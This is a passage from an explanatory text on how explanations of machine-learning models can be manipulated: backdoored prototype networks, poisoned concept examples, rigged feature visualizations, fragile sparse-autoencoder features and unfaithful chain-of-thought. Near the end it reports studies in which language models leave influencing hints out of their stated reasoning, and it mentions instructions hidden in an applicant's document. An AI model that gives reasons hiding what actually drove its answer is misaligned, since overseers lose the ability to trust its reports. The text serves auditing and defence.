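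The network can do this because it measures resemblance between lists of numbers. For a prototype made of up to four small patches, the similarity is

Σₖ (pₖ · zₖ) / (‖pₖ‖ ‖zₖ‖)

where pₖ represents a patch of the prototype and zₖ a patch of the new image. A bird's wing and a car's bonnet can score highly even though nobody would confuse them. The car explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, because the network really does use those stored numbers. It also shows that a plausible prototype is weak evidence that the network sees the resemblance a person sees. A bird expert would reject a whole car immediately, but Baniecki and Biecek point out that the manipulation might be hard to discover if the display shows only small patches.

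Their other attacks place a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85% accuracy. With a simple backdoor, one prototype highlights the trigger and reveals the attack. A "disguising" attack changes the label but shows the original explanation, while a "red herring" attack also changes the explanation to draw attention away from the trigger.

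Whether the disguising attack preserves the explanation depends on what is compared. PIP-Net calculates the label from its prototype scores alone, so, as with the loan applicant's SHAP shares, the attack can't change the label without changing at least one score. It can still preserve the highlighted regions that a doctor sees, so the doctor might miss a difference that software comparing the scores would find.

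### Concepts and pictures of what a network detects

A developer may want to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) answers this with a set of striped images and a set of random ones. It finds a direction v inside the network that separates the two sets, then measures how fast the zebra score rises in that direction:

S = ∇h(z) · v

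Here z is the network's internal representation of a zebra photograph, and h turns it into the zebra score. Averaging S over many zebra photographs gives the importance of stripes.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, alter the striped example images but not the network or the zebra photographs. They change each example by at most 8 levels out of 255 so that its internal representation moves towards the average of 1,000 unrelated images. The direction v then no longer represents stripes. This resembles the attack on SHAP's comparison group because both corrupt the reference data behind the explanation.

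The experiment used 40 striped images and repeated the test with 70 different random sets.

| Layer of the network | Original score | Score after random noise | Scores after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Random noise made a large difference only in mixed3b, so the attack caused nearly all of the fall in the other layers. The scores stayed positive, however, so whether a developer would conclude that stripes don't matter depends on how they compare with the scores for random images.

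The attack can also raise a concept's apparent importance. Brown and Kvinge made corgis seem more important for recognising honeycombs by pushing pictures of corgis towards pictures of honeycomb textures. An attacker who wants the model withdrawn might prefer an explanation this implausible. Brown and Kvinge give the example of making a stop-sign classifier appear to depend on blue sky.

The attacker must be able to edit the example images and have access to the model or a substitute for it. Images altered using one network also lowered the stripe scores in most of the tested layers of two networks with different architectures. A single edit can do lasting damage because researchers reuse example sets. An auditor who collects her own striped images avoids this attack.

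The altered examples also disrupted feature visualization, which creates an image that strongly activates one unit of a network. Brown and Kvinge used a version that steers the image towards a concept such as stripes. On a measure of visual difference between sets of images, two runs without manipulation differed by 0.26, while the images made with altered examples differed from those runs by 1.34 and 1.39. Brown and Kvinge found that random noise also affected the images.

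*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) fine-tunes the network instead. Feature visualization usually starts from a predictable kind of image, such as noise, and repeatedly changes it to increase a unit's activation. The attack reshapes the unit's response around that starting region so that the search leads to an image the attacker chose. Another term in the training objective keeps the network's behaviour close to the original. Like the attack on counterfactuals, this one depends on knowing where a search begins, so an obvious test for an auditor is to vary the starting point.

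Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without needing examples of them. The autoencoder represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then label the features. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that, in most of the settings they tested, tiny adversarial changes to the input could manipulate which concepts appeared, with little effect on the language model itself.

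The dictionaries also vary without an attacker. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The dictionaries had only about 30% of their features in common. A missing concept is therefore poor evidence of tampering. A model's owner could also exploit this variation by training several dictionaries and publishing the one that looks best.

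### Explanations that a language model writes about its own answer

Suppose the lender replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the application and writes both a decision and the reasons for it. The notation g(f, x) assumed a separate explainer that an auditor could run again with her own settings. Here, one process produces both outputs, and the order in which it writes them matters:

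- Reasons first: P(reasons | x) × P(decision | x, reasons)
- Decision first: P(decision | x) × P(reasons | x, decision)

If a model writes its decision before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the decision, and an attacker can change them without changing it. If the model writes the reasons first, changing them may change the decision too. Even then, the model may not have relied on them, because it could reach the same decision from the application alone. A researcher can test this by editing the reasons and checking whether the decision changes.

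A language model's stated reasons can be unfaithful even when no attacker has manipulated them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures are not estimates for current systems.

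Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. They reported rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's low rate doesn't contradict its poor result with hints, because a model can answer consistently and still leave out something that influenced its answer.

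Neither experiment is an explanation attack, because the researchers didn't try to control the reasons the model gave. But the hint experiment suggests how an attacker could benefit from ordinary unfaithfulness. If a sentence in an applicant's cover letter sways the decision and the model usually leaves such influences out of its reasons, the applicant gets a normal-looking explanation without having to manipulate it. The baseline for judging an attack is therefore how often the model omits such influences when there is no attack, just as random noise is the baseline for attacks on heat maps.

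### What counts as the same explanation

Distances between lists of scores don't carry over to text. Swapping "debt" and "income" in "We rejected you because of your debt, not your income" reverses the reason without changing which words are used. "Your debts are too high" and "You owe too much" give the same reason but share almost no words. Limiting an attacker's changes to the input by counting changed characters has a similar weakness. In an example from *Robust Text Classification* (2023), replacing "saint" with "street" moved a prototype network's closest examples from people and organisations to places. The edit is small, but it could lead a human reader to make the same mistake.

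A more useful comparison would cover the factors each text names, whether each factor helped or hurt, and what the text advises. The other forms of explanation need a similar choice between a strict and a looser meaning of "preserved".

| Form | Strict meaning | Looser meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Same features, changed by the same amounts | Same features and directions, at a similar cost |
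| Prototype | Same training images and scores | Other images that show the same features |
| Concept | Same scores | Same concepts judged important |
| Visualization | Same picture | A picture that people would describe in the same way |
| Text | Same wording | Same factors, directions and advice |

The looser meaning usually suits an attack on a human reader, and the strict one suits a software check. An application that uses a language model may give different reasons each time even when nobody has manipulated it, so its genuine explanation is a range of texts. A researcher needs to collect many texts from the original application before deciding that an altered application's explanation falls outside that range.

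The adversary may also be harder to identify. A lender could instruct the model never to mention postcode, which is system manipulation and needs no optimisation. An applicant could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document. Training that rewards pleasant explanations could also produce false ones without any adversary, in which case the lender needs to test for faithfulness before it considers attacks. The applicant receives the same false reason either way, and the absence of an attacker would probably not excuse the lender under the European court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".
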